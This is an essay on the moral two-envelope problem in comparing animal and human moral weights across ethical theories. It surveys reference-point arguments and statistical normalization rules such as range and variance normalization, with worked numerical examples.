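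The ratios alone don't favour the elephants. Suppose scientists had instead measured the elephants, found that the pair would score 2, and thought the human equally likely to score 1 or 4. The elephants would still be worth either twice as much as the human or half as much, but the human would have the higher expected score, 2.5 against 2. These are the figures for k = 4 in the table above, and the original figures are for k = 1. When the uncertainty is factual, the two rows describe different states of knowledge, and someone can tell which is theirs by asking what the scientists have measured, but when the uncertainty is moral, both rows describe the same state of knowledge in different units.

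Tomasik concludes that the moral version can't be solved the way the envelope version can. He warns against averaging an animal's weight across moral views, though he doesn't object to averaging across empirical hypotheses about sentience. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the view that a chicken matters 2/3 as much as a human and the view that it matters 1/10 as much. The average is about 0.38. But on the same two views, a human matters as much as 1.5 or 10 chickens. Those figures average 5.75, which makes a chicken worth only about 0.17 of a human. Tomasik would rather have representatives of the two views bargain over resources in a moral parliament than choose between 0.38 and 0.17.

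Examples like this one make averaging look more natural than it is, because both views are utilitarian and seem to differ only in one number. Few people would expect to find an exchange rate between a stubbed toe, which matters to a utilitarian, and a small lie, which matters to someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself. If we assume the lie is equally likely to be half as bad as the stubbed toe or twice as bad, either one comes out 25% worse than the other on average, depending on which we use as the unit. It is also unclear whether a prohibition on stealing should count as −5, −100 or minus infinity in a utilitarian sum. The exchange rate can be just as open between two utilitarian theories that weigh animals differently.

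A compromise between the theories avoids the paradox only if it is precisely specified. Tomasik considers one on which an individual's value has two parts, one that depends on brain size and one that is equal for everyone. He doubts this theory because it could give an insect and a bacterium almost the same value, and he finds it more plausible that value grows less than proportionally with brain size. The theory is still a useful test case. If the size of the equal part is known, there is a single scale and no paradox. But if someone is unsure whether the equal part is tiny or enormous, the result depends on which part they hold fixed. If they fix the brain-size part, the enormous value dominates the average and brain size hardly matters, whereas if they fix the equal part, brain size matters a great deal.

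### Comparing theories and comparing people

Tomasik argues that the moral two-envelope problem is the same problem as comparing utility between people. Suppose Ann and Ben have to take a holiday together. Compared with staying at home, Ann would gain twice as much from the seaside as from the mountains, and Ben would gain twice as much from the mountains as from the seaside. To choose the holiday with the greater total benefit, we need to know how Ann's gains compare with Ben's. If we value the mountains at 1 for both, the seaside has a total of 2.5 and the mountains 2. If we value the seaside at 1 for both, the totals are reversed. As with the two travellers choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, we can't tell from preferences alone which calculation to use.

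The parallel between comparing utility across people and comparing value across moral theories is well established. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call the two problems "formally analogous" and look for a method that would handle both. Tomasik knows of no satisfactory way to compare utility between people, so he doubts that there is one for theories, though he says he has read little of the literature on moral uncertainty.

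Comparisons between people and comparisons between theories share a formal structure, but that doesn't guarantee that the same evidence is available for both. People have nervous systems, and they wince, complain and recover in similar ways. Some philosophers have suggested that members of one species should have similarly structured utility functions, which would make their utilities comparable. In *Intraspecific economics*, Schulz (2025) does not find this argument compelling. Even if it worked for people, it would have no direct counterpart for theories, which have no common ancestry or biology. Fairness considerations don't automatically carry over to theories either. Giving Ben's holiday less weight than Ann's may be unfair to Ben, but giving the neuron theory a small scale factor isn't unfair to the theory.

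On the other hand, theories sometimes have more in common than people do. Relieving pain has value under both the head-counting theory and the neuron theory, so one could try to build a common unit from it.

The problem can also arise for a single person who is unsure of their own preferences. Tomasik quotes a 2013 example by someone writing as AlexMennen. You are sure that you prefer outcome B to A, and C to B, but not by how much. The improvement from A to C might be two or ten times the improvement from A to B, and you give each possibility a credence of 1/2. You can choose either B for certain or a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A.

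If we set A at 0 and B at 1, then C is worth 2 or 10, and the lottery is worth 1/2 × 0.2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. This is more than B's value of 1, so the lottery is the better choice. If we instead set A at 0 and C at 1, the lottery is worth 0.2 whichever possibility is true. B is then worth 1/2 or 1/10, an average of 0.3, so B is the better choice.

The result here also depends on the scale factor. Let the scores on the first possibility be 0, 1 and 2, and multiply the second possibility's scores of 0, 1 and 10 by k. The lottery wins when k is greater than 0.6. Giving B the same value on both possibilities sets k to 1, while doing this for C sets it to 0.2. Each possibility gives a complete ranking of gambles, so you would take B if you were certain of the first, where the lottery is worth only 0.4, and the lottery if you were certain of the second, where it is worth 2. The example leaves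 out how much worse it would be to miss the lottery on the second possibility than to miss B on the first.

### Chickens, humans and a budget

Holden Karnofsky wrote about this problem in January 2018 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was then deciding how to divide its funds between causes. He described two broad views, an animal-inclusive one on which most of the fish, birds and mammals that a funder could help cheaply have at least 1% as much moral weight as a human, and a human-centric one on which they have effectively none. The stakes were large because the organisation estimated that corporate campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar spent.

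Karnofsky set out two ways of comparing the views. Method A measures value in improved human lives. An improved chicken life is then worth more than 1% of an improved human life on the animal-inclusive view, and nothing on the human-centric view. Someone with more than 10% credence in the animal-inclusive view should therefore value an improved chicken life at more than 0.1% of an improved human life, which would probably direct a lot of money to animal welfare. Method B measures value in improved chicken lives. An improved human life is then worth fewer than 100 improved chicken lives on the animal-inclusive view, and an astronomical number on the human-centric view. Someone with more than 10% credence in the human-centric view should therefore act almost as if they were certain of it.

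A hypothetical example of Karnofsky's shows how much these methods differ. Suppose that a dollar spent on cage-free campaigns improves 1,000 chicken-years of life, while a charity that helps humans needs $500 to improve one human-year by an equivalent amount. If an agent has 50% credence in each view and chickens count for 1% as much as humans on the animal-inclusive one, method A values a chicken-year at 0.5% of a human-year. Each dollar spent on the campaigns then does as much good as improving five human-years, which makes them 2,500 times as cost-effective as the human charity. They would remain more cost-effective as long as the agent's credence in the animal-inclusive view stayed above 0.02%.

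Method B can reverse this with the same credences. A human-year is worth 100 chicken-years on the animal-inclusive view. If it is worth more than about a million chicken-years on the human-centric view, the average is above 500,000, and the human charity does more good per dollar. If chickens have no weight at all on the human-centric view, a human-year is worth infinitely many chicken-years, and any nonzero credence in that view puts the human charity first.

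As St. Jules explains in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024), method A averages the value of a chicken divided by the value of a human, and method B averages the value of a human divided by the value of a chicken. As with the envelopes, the two averages are not inverses. In the hypothetical example, the first average is 0.005 and the second is either extremely large or infinite.

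Karnofsky found method A more intuitive. It implies that more value is at stake in the world on the animal-inclusive view, which seems right, since that view adds the interests of animals to those of humans. Method B awkwardly requires a chicken's life to have the same value on both views, although the human-centric view gives it effectively no value. St. Jules goes further and defends a human unit, arguing that people understand the value of welfare through their own experience. But Karnofsky saw no clear principle for choosing between the methods, and he considered dividing the money between the views instead of comparing them.

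The two views differ over more than whether chickens are conscious. That question is factual, and a funder could average over the answers as with the brain measurements. Karnofsky thought the evidence couldn't justify high confidence that animals lack consciousness, and he didn't rest the human-centric view on that claim. He suggested that people might hold the view because they believe they have special obligations to other humans, which is a moral reason, or because they distrust explicit estimates of moral weight made in near-total ignorance, which is a view about method. The funder therefore faces several kinds of uncertainty and can average over only some of them without choosing a scale factor.

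### How much of the classic puzzle carries over?

In both cases, someone wrongly concludes that one option is better because a ratio averages more than 1, although the inverse ratio does too. Ackermans's diagnosis also applies to both, because the calculation uses a unit that may differ in size between possibilities. Someone who sets the value of sparing a human at 1 on both theories has assumed that sparing a human is equally valuable on both.

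We can't check that assumption for moral theories the way we can for the envelopes. Shares of the total are a safe unit for the envelopes, and they come to 1/3 and 2/3, the same figures the zero-one rule gives for the elephants and the human. But Ackermans's proof that shares are safe relies on comparing the size of the total across possibilities, which we can do in pounds. To give the zero-one rule the same guarantee, we would have to know that sparing all three individuals is as valuable on the neuron theory as on the head-counting theory. This is the claim that k equals 2, and the value of k is what we were trying to find out.

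With the envelopes, we also know the answer in advance. Someone shuffled them, so neither can be the better choice, and any calculation that favours switching must contain a mistake. We have no such guarantee when choosing between the elephants and the human, so one choice may be better. The ratio is two to one on one theory and one to two on the other only because of the numbers Tomasik chose, and adding a third elephant would break the symmetry. So we can't test a proposed unit by asking whether it makes the options equal.

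We also can't repair the calculation by adjusting the probabilities, as statisticians do with the envelopes. If we can list the possible pairs of sums and give each a probability, we can work out what switching is worth at every amount. In the elephant case, the corresponding list would have to give the value of sparing the human and the value of sparing the elephants on each theory, all on one scale, and we couldn't write it without already having a value for k.

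Someone who reasons from ratios between the theories makes the same mistake as the chooser with the envelopes, who lets one letter stand for £10 in one case and £20 in the other. If a and b are the sizes of the two theories' units, the expected value of sparing the elephants is a + b/4 and that of sparing the human is a/2 + b/2. The person who reasons from ratios never writes down a or b. They set b equal to a when they start from the human and to 4a when they start from the elephants, and they take the results for two facts about the same choice. The puzzles still differ, because the amounts in the envelopes are comparable while the two theories' units have no common meaning. Neither sum contains an error that we could correct to find how large b is compared with a, which is a good reason not to expect the classic solution to work.

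## Can a shared reference point supply the missing unit?

A reference point is an outcome or experience whose value we hold equal across theories, so that it can serve as their common unit. If the two theories in the elephant case shared one, we could give it the same score on both and work out the missing scale factor. The two obvious candidates, the human's pain and an elephant's pain, lead to opposite choices, so anyone who uses one has to explain why it is better than the other.

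### Measuring from our own experience

St. Jules argues that human welfare is the better candidate because we know it directly. Someone who burns a hand knows how bad it feels without a theory of pain. Learning that a human brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion wouldn't make them think the burn mattered less. We value the experience first, and our theories of pain are attempts to explain it.

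He compares this with finding out that ice is water. Someone who had already measured all the liquid water in the world would conclude that there was more water than they had thought, but not more liquid water. In the same way, if we found evidence that elephants feel pain much as we do, we would conclude that the world contains more suffering than we had thought, but not that a burn is any better or worse for a human.

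If St. Jules is right, much of the apparent moral uncertainty about animals is factual uncertainty about how much of what happens in us also happens in them. The head-counting theory and the neuron theory become rival guesses about how much an elephant feels, and our own experience plays the role that brain measurements play in Tomasik's factual version. We should then calculate in human units and spare the elephants. The opposite calculation would be wrong because it holds fixed the elephants' pain, which is what we are uncertain about.

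The same reasoning could connect theories of consciousness that have very little in common. Integrated information theory roughly identifies consciousness with the way a system integrates information, and global workspace theory with making information available throughout the brain. Neither theory has a rule for converting its quantities into the other's. But both are meant to explain the same human experiences, so we can give those experiences the same value under both.

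The argument is weaker if the neuron theory is a moral claim. Someone might believe that an elephant and a human can feel exactly the same pain, but that the human's pain matters more because it involves more neurons. Facts about how the pain feels would not settle whether it matters more. St. Jules accepts that some questions are moral in this way, such as whether to count overlapping conscious systems in one brain separately.

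### Three problems with units

Derek Shiller defends a human unit on similar grounds. His example is the Moral Weights Project, in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated how much welfare various farmed animals are capable of. The researchers combined several theories about which features of an animal's brain and behaviour are evidence of its capacity for pleasure and pain. Each farmed species' score differed between theories, but humans always scored 1 and non-existence always scored 0. Shiller describes three problems that can arise from averaging scores like these.

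He calls one of them the pinning problem. Ackermans found the same problem in the argument for switching: the size of the unit varies between possibilities. Whether this is a mistake depends partly on what the person cares about. Shiller imagines Spencer, who only wants to do well compared with Trish and would rather have $2 when she has $1 than $500 when she has $1,000. If Trish picks an envelope, Spencer should pick the other one, because he cares about the ratio between their amounts and the other envelope contains, on average, 1.25 times as much as hers.

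The ratio incorporation problem is about what to revise when we learn a ratio. Suppose a donation to a tuberculosis charity is equally likely to do ten times as much good as the same donation to a lead-removal charity or half as much. If we already know the value of the tuberculosis donation and call it 1, the lead donation is worth 0.1 or 2, an average of 1.05, so the lead charity is slightly better. If we instead know the value of the lead donation and call that 1, the tuberculosis donation is worth 10 or 0.5, an average of 5.25, so the tuberculosis charity is far better. We can't tell from the ratios alone which charity to support.

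A commenter suggested using the geometric mean instead, which for two equally likely ratios is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of 0.1 and 2 is about 0.45, and that of 10 and 0.5 is about 2.24. These are inverses, so the result no longer depends on the unit. But the result can still be wrong: if we know what the tuberculosis donation achieves, the lead donation has the higher expected value, yet the geometric mean makes it look less than half as good. Shiller replied that there is no right way to combine the ratios without knowing what they are based on.

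His metric locality problem is that two scales may have no connection, as with degrees Fahrenheit and euros. Other comparisons seem meaningful but have no obvious answer, such as whether Nigel Richards is better at Scrabble than Magnus Carlsen is at chess. Where a conversion exists, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, two matching points are enough to determine it. For welfare, Shiller uses non-existence as one matching point and the human capacity for welfare as the other.

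With both points fixed, a human unit has the same size whichever theory is right, and new evidence about a ratio always changes the animal's score instead of the human's. But the project could fix both points because it assumed a single moral theory, hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter. Its researchers were mostly uncertain about what counts as evidence of pain, not about what pain is worth. Comparing different moral theories requires a further argument.

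### Theories that share a reason

Shiller starts by comparing hedonism with a variant that also gives some value to personal autonomy. He stipulates that both theories value pleasure and pain for exactly the same reasons, so it is reasonable to give a particular pain the same score on both. The variant already specifies how much pain a given amount of autonomy is worth, so autonomy can be scored on the same scale.

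Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, works out a similar case in more detail. Clara is sure that pleasure is good in itself but unsure whether beauty is. Let a hedon be some fixed amount of pleasure, and let an aestheton be the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the theory that values both. If Clara's credence in the pleasure-only theory is p, the expected value of an option is

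hedons + (1 − p) × aesthetons

Suppose Clara can pay for a party that produces 10 hedons or a garden that produces 4 hedons and 9 aesthetons. With even credences, the party is worth 10 and the garden is worth 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. If she has only 20% credence in the pleasure-only theory, the garden is worth 4 + 0.8 × 9 = 11.2 and she should choose it. Nobody can reverse these results by using beauty as the unit, because beauty has no value under one of the theories. Clara's case is much easier than the elephant case because it has only one natural reference point.

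This method can correct carelessly assigned scores. The essay *multiplier arguments are often flawed* gives the example of a funder with 50% credence in hedonism. If hedonism is true, animal welfare work does 500 times as much good as global health work, but under the rival theory the stakes are larger and global health work is better.

| | Animal welfare | Global health |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 500 | 1 |
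| Rival theory, as first described | 1 | 1,000 |
| Rival theory, if it values pain as hedonism does | 500 | 1,000 |

On the original figures, global health has the higher average, 500.5 against 250.5. Shiller points out that a theory which gives pain as much weight as hedonism does, and gives weight to human flourishing as well, shouldn't reduce the value of relieving animals' pain from 500 to 1. If we restore the 500, the averages are 500.5 and 500, which is nearly a tie. The remaining disagreement is about whether flourishing is worth that much more than freedom from pain.

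Two theories can agree that something is valuable without giving us a shared unit. In Tarsney's example, Clara would accept the pleasure-only theory only if there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. If there are no such facts, she thinks morality is just the pursuit of what people happen to value, including pleasure, beauty and friendship. Both views value pleasure, but for such different reasons that we have no obvious ground for giving it the same score on both.

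Some theories have no good in common. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of one theory on which only happiness has value in itself and another on which only virtue does. Tarsney thinks we can sometimes connect such theories through a third. If the agent also has some credence in a theory that values both happiness and virtue, its exchange rate links the other two. But this works only if every such theory the agent takes seriously has the same exchange rate. If a unit of virtue is worth two units of happiness on one of them and half a unit on another, the agent faces the same two-envelope problem as in the elephant case.

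Even an imprecise link can be useful. Tarsney describes Simone, who is torn between utilitarianism and a theory that gives people below some threshold of wellbeing twice as much weight as people above it. It isn't clear whether the second theory gives more weight to the badly off than utilitarianism does, less weight to the well off, or both. If its advocates think deprivation is an additional evil, the well off should count the same on both theories. If they think people who already have enough can demand less of others, the badly off should count the same. Tarsney suggests that even without such an explanation, we can say the badly off count between one and two times as much on the second theory as they do on utilitarianism.

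Suppose Simone's credences are even and she can give b units of welfare to the badly off or a units to the well off. Let r be the weight of the badly off on the second theory, so that the well off have a weight of r/2. Helping the badly off is better when

b × (1 + r) > a × (1 + r/2)

This holds if a is less than 4/3 of b when r is 1, and if a is less than 3/2 of b when r is 2. So Simone should help the badly off if the well off would gain less than 4/3 times as much, and the well off if they would gain more than 3/2 times as much. Her uncertainty about the scale matters only when the ratio is between these figures.

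Tarsney calls a group of theories that we can compare in this way a comparability class. He admits that these classes may be few and small. They are still enough to answer the objection that the problem of units makes all averaging across moral theories impossible, because an agent could average within each class and use a different method between classes.

### Changing our minds as little as possible

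Stefan Riedener proposed in 2019 that we can compare moral theories even when nothing in the theories themselves settles the comparison. On his constructivist account, a comparison is true because an ideally reasonable person would arrive at it when working out what to do under moral uncertainty. Such a person would follow norms of good belief, such as keeping their views simple and coherent, and wouldn't assume without explanation that they had always badly misjudged their most ordinary moral reasons.

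He applies this to someone unsure whether to accept total utilitarianism, which values total welfare, or a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The total view includes all the person-affecting view's reasons to help existing people and adds reasons to create happy new people. The person's beliefs therefore change least if the reasons to help existing people are equally strong on both views.

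This usually favours the total view. Suppose we can either give existing people 10 units of welfare or create new people whose lives will contain 200 units. Helping existing people is worth 10 on both views, so its expected value is 10. With 10% credence in the total view, creating the new people has an expected value of 0.1 × 200 = 20. Someone who is 90% confident that there is no reason to create the new people should apparently create them anyway.

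Riedener's answer is more complicated for a Kantian version of the person-affecting view. Someone moving between Kantian ethics and total utilitarianism may have misjudged many reasons. Reasons to help people might be stronger under total utilitarianism, while reasons to keep promises or respect rights might be stronger under Kantian ethics. The norms then conflict, and the person has to balance them.

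St. Jules doubts that even the simpler comparison works. People who hold a person-affecting view may think that what matters is whether things go better from someone's point of view, rather than think of welfare as a quantity to promote. Merely possible people have no point of view. The reason these people have for relieving an existing person's pain might then be quite different from a total utilitarian's.

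The account also seems to make the scale factor depend on the everyday moral judgements a person starts with. Two people with the same credences in the same theories might have good reason to use different scales because they have different judgements to preserve. That may be acceptable for individuals trying to respond sensibly to their own doubts, but it is less helpful for a group that needs one scale for a shared budget.

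### Aliens who reason the same way

The case for a human unit has an awkward consequence, which a critic writing as titotal illustrates with a rescue in space. A human and an alien have just met when an accident sends a companion of each drifting away, and they can save only one of the two. To make the comparison easy, titotal assumes that moral worth is proportional to the number of neurons. The human has N neurons and guesses that the alien has a 50% chance of having the same number, a 25% chance of having a tenth as many and a 25% chance of having ten times as many. The alien's expected number is

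0.5 × N + 0.25 × N/10 + 0.25 × 10N = 3.025N

So the human decides to save the alien companion. The alien reasons the same way from its own neuron count and decides to save the human companion. Titotal thinks they should recognise the symmetry, treat the companions equally and save whichever is easier to reach.

Shiller replies that the human and the alien each have evidence the other lacks, because each knows only its own experience from the inside. Their disagreement is no stranger than two people looking in different envelopes and both wanting to swap. This defence works for some pairs of envelopes. If the possible pairs are (£10, £20), (£20, £40) and (£40, £80), all equally likely, someone who finds £20 and someone who finds £40 should both want to swap. But the odds that the other envelope holds more can't be the same for every amount they might find. Neurons are a common unit, so the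 human needs some prior expectation about how many neurons intelligent beings have, and should be less keen to favour the alien if the human number turns out to be high.

Lukas Finnveden presses the objection by imagining someone who has lost all memory of pleasure and pain. This person thinks an alien's welfare might be worth half as much as a human's, the same, or twice as much, and is indifferent about which of them to help. So they would accept a penny to switch from helping the alien to helping the human. They then experience human life, start measuring everything in human units, and conclude that helping the alien has the higher expected value, so they pay two pennies to switch back. They were certain from the start to lose a penny overall, because they would have reached the same conclusion whatever human life had been like.

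Shiller answers that the loss depends on an odd set of initial probabilities. If human and alien experience can each be worth 1 or 2, and one is always twice the other, someone who finds that human experience is worth 2 learns that alien experience is worth 1 and should help the human. Alien experience is equally likely to be worth half or twice as much as human experience after every possible discovery only if the initial probabilities are unusual. Alien experience might have a higher maximum value than human experience, but then the person should have favoured the alien from the beginning and refused the first penny. Or the probability might be spread so thinly over infinitely many values that each has a probability of zero. Such distributions lead to predictable losses for reasons unrelated to humans and aliens.

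Statisticians make the same point about envelopes, and it is correct, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who uses it to defend the human unit. One respondent to Shiller grants that a prior would remove the problem, and asks why nobody has used one. Using one would mean estimating how bad pain was likely to be before we had ever felt any, then asking whether it turned out to be worse than we expected. If it did, that would be evidence that humans matter more, relative to animals, than we would otherwise think. The respondent doubts that this makes sense, because there is no common unit in which to state a prior about how much to value different experiences.

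St. Jules instead accepts that the human and the alien will disagree. He compares them to people who have tried apples and oranges and prefer different fruits. In his view, the human and the alien have formed different concepts of suffering from their own experiences, and they can make a deal if acting separately on their preferences would leave both worse off. He suggests that the change in Finnveden's example may also be closer to a change in preferences than to learning a fact.

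This reply is hard to combine with the claim that the uncertainty is factual. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites a theorem that, under broad conditions, free evidence about the world cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. The usual theorem doesn't cover uncertainty about one's own values, although the paper proves a counterpart for one way of refining them. If experiencing human life only provides evidence, someone with a sensible prior shouldn't be able to predict which way it will change their mind. If it changes what they value, they can answer the charge of bad updating, but the disagreement between human units and alien units is then about values again.

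The problem can also arise between humans. Another critic imagines two people who are unsure whether bednets or deworming does more good. One studies bednets and the other deworming. Each learns roughly how much good their own programme does, but still thinks the other is equally likely to be half or twice as good, and so expects to do 25% more good by switching. Their expertise would make each of them 10% more effective at the programme they studied, but both switch and lose this advantage. St. Jules is somewhat inclined to commit in advance not to switch. Each person knows they could have gathered evidence that would have led them to stay, and it seems wrong to ignore this just because they gathered different evidence.

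### More than one human reference point

People also have to decide which human experience to use as the unit. Suppose one person is in pain and another has failed to get something they had good reason to want. We might think the pain is equally likely to matter half as much or twice as much as the frustrated desire. As with the lie and the stubbed toe, the answer depends on which of the two we use as the unit. St. Jules gives essentially this example and accepts that the paradox returns.

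The problem can arise even for a single kind of experience. We may be unsure how our worst pain compares with an ordinary headache, particularly if we rely on memory. We also don't know whether we feel things more or less intensely than most people. If each of us uses our own pain as the unit and allows that other people might feel twice as much or half as much, we should all conclude that other people matter more than we do. This is the same problem as in the alien case, though it involves only humans.

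St. Jules proposes doing the calculation separately for each reference point, such as a particular pain or desire, and then combining the results with a method that needs no common unit, such as a moral parliament. He would average across reference points only if we had a way to compare them.

The choice matters less if every reference point gives a similar answer. Let H be the moral weight of a human and C that of a chicken, both measured from the same reference point and never negative. St. Jules assumes that whatever value H might reach, C is at least half as likely to reach a hundredth of that value. In symbols,

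P(C ≥ x/100) ≥ 1/2 × P(H ≥ x) for every x above 0

The expected value of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve showing the probability that it is at least x. Replacing x by x/100 shrinks that area by a factor of 100, and the assumption reduces it by at most another half. So

E[C] ≥ 1/2 × 1/100 × E[H] = 0.005 × E[H]

If the assumption holds for every reference point, a chicken is worth at least 0.5% of a human in expectation, whichever one we use. Karnofsky's method A gives the same figure, but it relies on one privileged human experience.

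The assumption is plausible for pain, since a broken bone or a burn could well be about as bad for a chicken as for a person. It is less secure for duties and rights. Immanuel Kant thought we have duties only to rational beings, while Tom Regan and Christine Korsgaard defend duties to animals on partly Kantian grounds. They may be applying Kant's reasons more widely, or describing a different and much weaker kind of reason. St. Jules leaves this question open. Answering it would require comparing moral theories, so we can't use the inequality to make that comparison.

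### Is suffering a purely factual matter?

Carl Shulman and Tomasik doubt that there is always a fact about how much another creature suffers, because they think "suffering" is partly a moral concept. Someone could know everything about the processes in an insect's nervous system and still have to decide which of them count as suffering. If so, some of our uncertainty about insects would remain moral even after careful measurement.

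Shiller finds this more convincing for insects than for chickens. He thinks we can be fairly confident that insects lack the robust kind of mental state that underlies our own consciousness, so the word "suffering" may not refer to anything definite in them. He adds that when the facts don't settle the matter, we could give a species a range of scores instead of one.

It is more honest to give a range than a precise figure, but we still have to choose a unit. Suppose that a broad conception of suffering includes simple reactions to damage, and that a human pain is bad partly because it contains a great many of them. On a narrower conception, a human pain is bad because of a further feature that insects lack. Both conceptions count a burned hand as bad, but they give different reasons, as Clara's two views of morality did for pleasure. If we hold the value of the burn fixed, insects may count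 for little or nothing on average. If we hold the value of the simple reaction fixed, insects count for much more on the broad conception, but a human might be worth vastly more than all of them on the narrow one. So human experience is the best unit when we are confident that the same kind of thing happens in the other animal and are unsure only how much of it happens.

### An agent with no experience of its own

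Another critic of St. Jules asks us to imagine a robot that feels nothing. By interviewing people, it might learn that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe, but it would have no idea how bad either is in absolute terms. A value of −1 for a stubbed toe on the true scale of welfare would be no more surprising to the robot than a value of −0.001.

The critic thinks our theories of welfare are in the robot's position. Suppose two theories agree about the simplest brain that can feel anything, but welfare is proportional to the number of neurons on the first theory and to the square of that number on the second. If a human brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the simplest one, a human is worth 1,000 simple creatures on the first theory and a million on the second. The critic thinks we could reasonably conclude that humans have much more welfare if the second theory is true. St.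 Jules would hold human welfare fixed and conclude that the simple creature has much less. If we give the two theories equal credence, a simple creature is worth about 1/2,000 of a human on average under his approach, but a human is worth about 500,000 simple creatures on average if we hold the creature's welfare fixed.

St. Jules agrees about the robot but denies that we are like it, since we can measure everything against experiences we have had. He accepts that an AI could be in the position Finnveden describes, with no welfare of its own to use as a unit, and suggests that it could use a moral parliament or some other method that doesn't require common units. An AI could adopt human units because people asked it to, but that wouldn't show that the human scale was correct.

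Such an agent could still compare some theories. Even if it had never felt pleasure, it could see that hedonism values pleasure for the same reasons as the theory that adds autonomy. For theories without a shared reason, it would need a method that makes no comparisons between them. Gustafsson argues that several such methods can recommend a series of choices that, according to every theory the agent takes seriously, has lower expected moral value than making the opposite choice each time.

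## Can theories be put on one scale by the spread of their scores?

An agent that has never felt pain can still see how widely a theory's scores are spread. The zero-one rule, which set the scale factor at 2 in the elephant case, relies on this, as do other statistical rules. Each rule uses some measure of the spread of a theory's scores over a set of options, and rescales the theories so that this measure is equal for all of them.

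### Six measures of spread

Suppose a theory gives scores x₁ to xₙ to n options, and the mean of these scores is m. Each rule divides the scores by a different quantity:

- Range (the zero-one rule): max − min
- Max-mean: max − m
- Mean-min: m − min
- Variance: the standard deviation, √((1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − m)²)
- Mean absolute difference: (1/n²) × ΣᵢΣⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, the average gap between two options
- Mean absolute deviation from the median: (1/n) × Σ|xᵢ − median|

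Dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation gives them a variance of 1. If a theory scores all options equally, every measure of spread is zero, so we can't divide by it. We can leave that theory's scores unchanged, since they never affect the choice.

Ted Lockhart proposed the range rule for moral theories in 2000 and compared it to counting every citizen's vote equally. In *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), Sepielli objected that the rule is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance from the mean to the maximum. The economist Amartya Sen had made the same complaint about comparisons between people, using a rule that amounts to mean-min. The other three rules come from *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, in which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord try to show that the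 choice between rules need not be arbitrary.

The choice can change what an agent should do. Suppose theory 1 scores three options 0 and three options 1, while theory 2 scores the six options −10, −1, −1, 1, 1 and 10. An agent with 12% credence in theory 1 has to choose between option P, which scores 1 on theory 1 and −1 on theory 2, and option Q, which scores 0 and 1. Theory 1 favours P by 1 point and theory 2 favours Q by 2.

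Under the range rule, we divide theory 1's scores by 1 and theory 2's by 20. The case for P is worth 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, and the case for Q is worth 0.88 × 2/20 = 0.088, so the agent should choose P. Under the variance rule, we divide by 0.5 and by √34, or about 5.83. The case for P is worth 0.12 × 1/0.5 = 0.24, and the case for Q is worth 0.88 × 2/5.83, or about 0.30, so the agent should choose Q.

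| Rule | Theory 1 divided by | Theory 2 divided by | Credence in theory 1 above which P wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 20 | 9.1% |
| Max-mean | 0.5 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Mean-min | 0.5 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.5 | 6 | 14.3% |
| Variance | 0.5 | 5.83 | 14.6% |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.5 | 4 | 20% |

Theory 2's range depends only on its two extreme options. The range rule shrinks all of theory 2's scores to fit those extremes, which leaves very little difference between the four middle options. The last three rules take every option into account, so they shrink theory 2's scores less.

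### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the rules by a principle of equal say, under which two theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. The aim is to stay neutral about which theory is right. Some ways of fixing the scale are clearly not neutral. For example, if we assume that total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds containing one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision about population, even at low credence.

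The principle counts against max-mean and mean-min. Suppose one theory scores five options 0 and a sixth −6, while another scores five options 0 and a sixth 6. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call theories like the first top-heavy, because most options are near the top, and theories like the second bottom-heavy. The two are mirror images, so they should presumably have equal influence. But the mean is −1 for the first theory and 1 for the second, so max-mean divides the top-heavy scores by 1 and the bottom-heavy scores by 5. This makes avoiding the −6 option five times as important as choosing the 6 option. Mean-min swaps the divisors, which makes choosing the 6 option five times as important as avoiding the −6 option.

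Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue against the range rule with the case of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a bounded form of utilitarianism. The utilitarian scores run from ten billion lives of agony up to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. Under the range rule, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as moving from the best outcome to the worst is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should therefore tell the truth, and they point out that this would hold even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. If her family has four members, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, she should lie only if that credence is below about one in five billion.

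This is a good reason to doubt the range rule, but the variance rule doesn't automatically give a better answer. If the absolutist theory scores forbidden acts 0 and all others 1, its standard deviation is at most 0.5, so a lie always scores at least two standard deviations below a permitted act. At 1% credence, that counts for at least 0.02 against lying. Saving four lives counts for 0.99 × 4/s in favor, where s is the standard deviation of the utilitarian scores, measured in lives. Sophie should lie only if s is less than 198. It may well be that small if we count only the ordinary options in one person's life, few of which affect many people. But if one option in a million would save ten billion lives, that option alone makes s about ten million, and Sophie should tell the murderer the truth.

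### Two arguments for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't rest their case on examples. They give two mathematical definitions of equal say and ask which rules satisfy them.

A theory that scores all options equally has no influence, however much credence we give it. So we might measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being equal. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are its two scores. Theories that score both options equally lie on a diagonal line. A theory with scores of −4 and 1 is about 3.54 units from this line, and one with scores of 3 and 4 is about 0.71 units from it. To give them equal influence, we would multiply the second theory's scores by five.

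The same method works for n options in n dimensions. The nearest point at which all scores are equal gives every option the theory's mean score, because the mean minimises the sum of squared differences. The distance to that point is

√(Σ(xᵢ − m)²) = √n × standard deviation

Since n is the same for every theory, equal distances mean equal variances.

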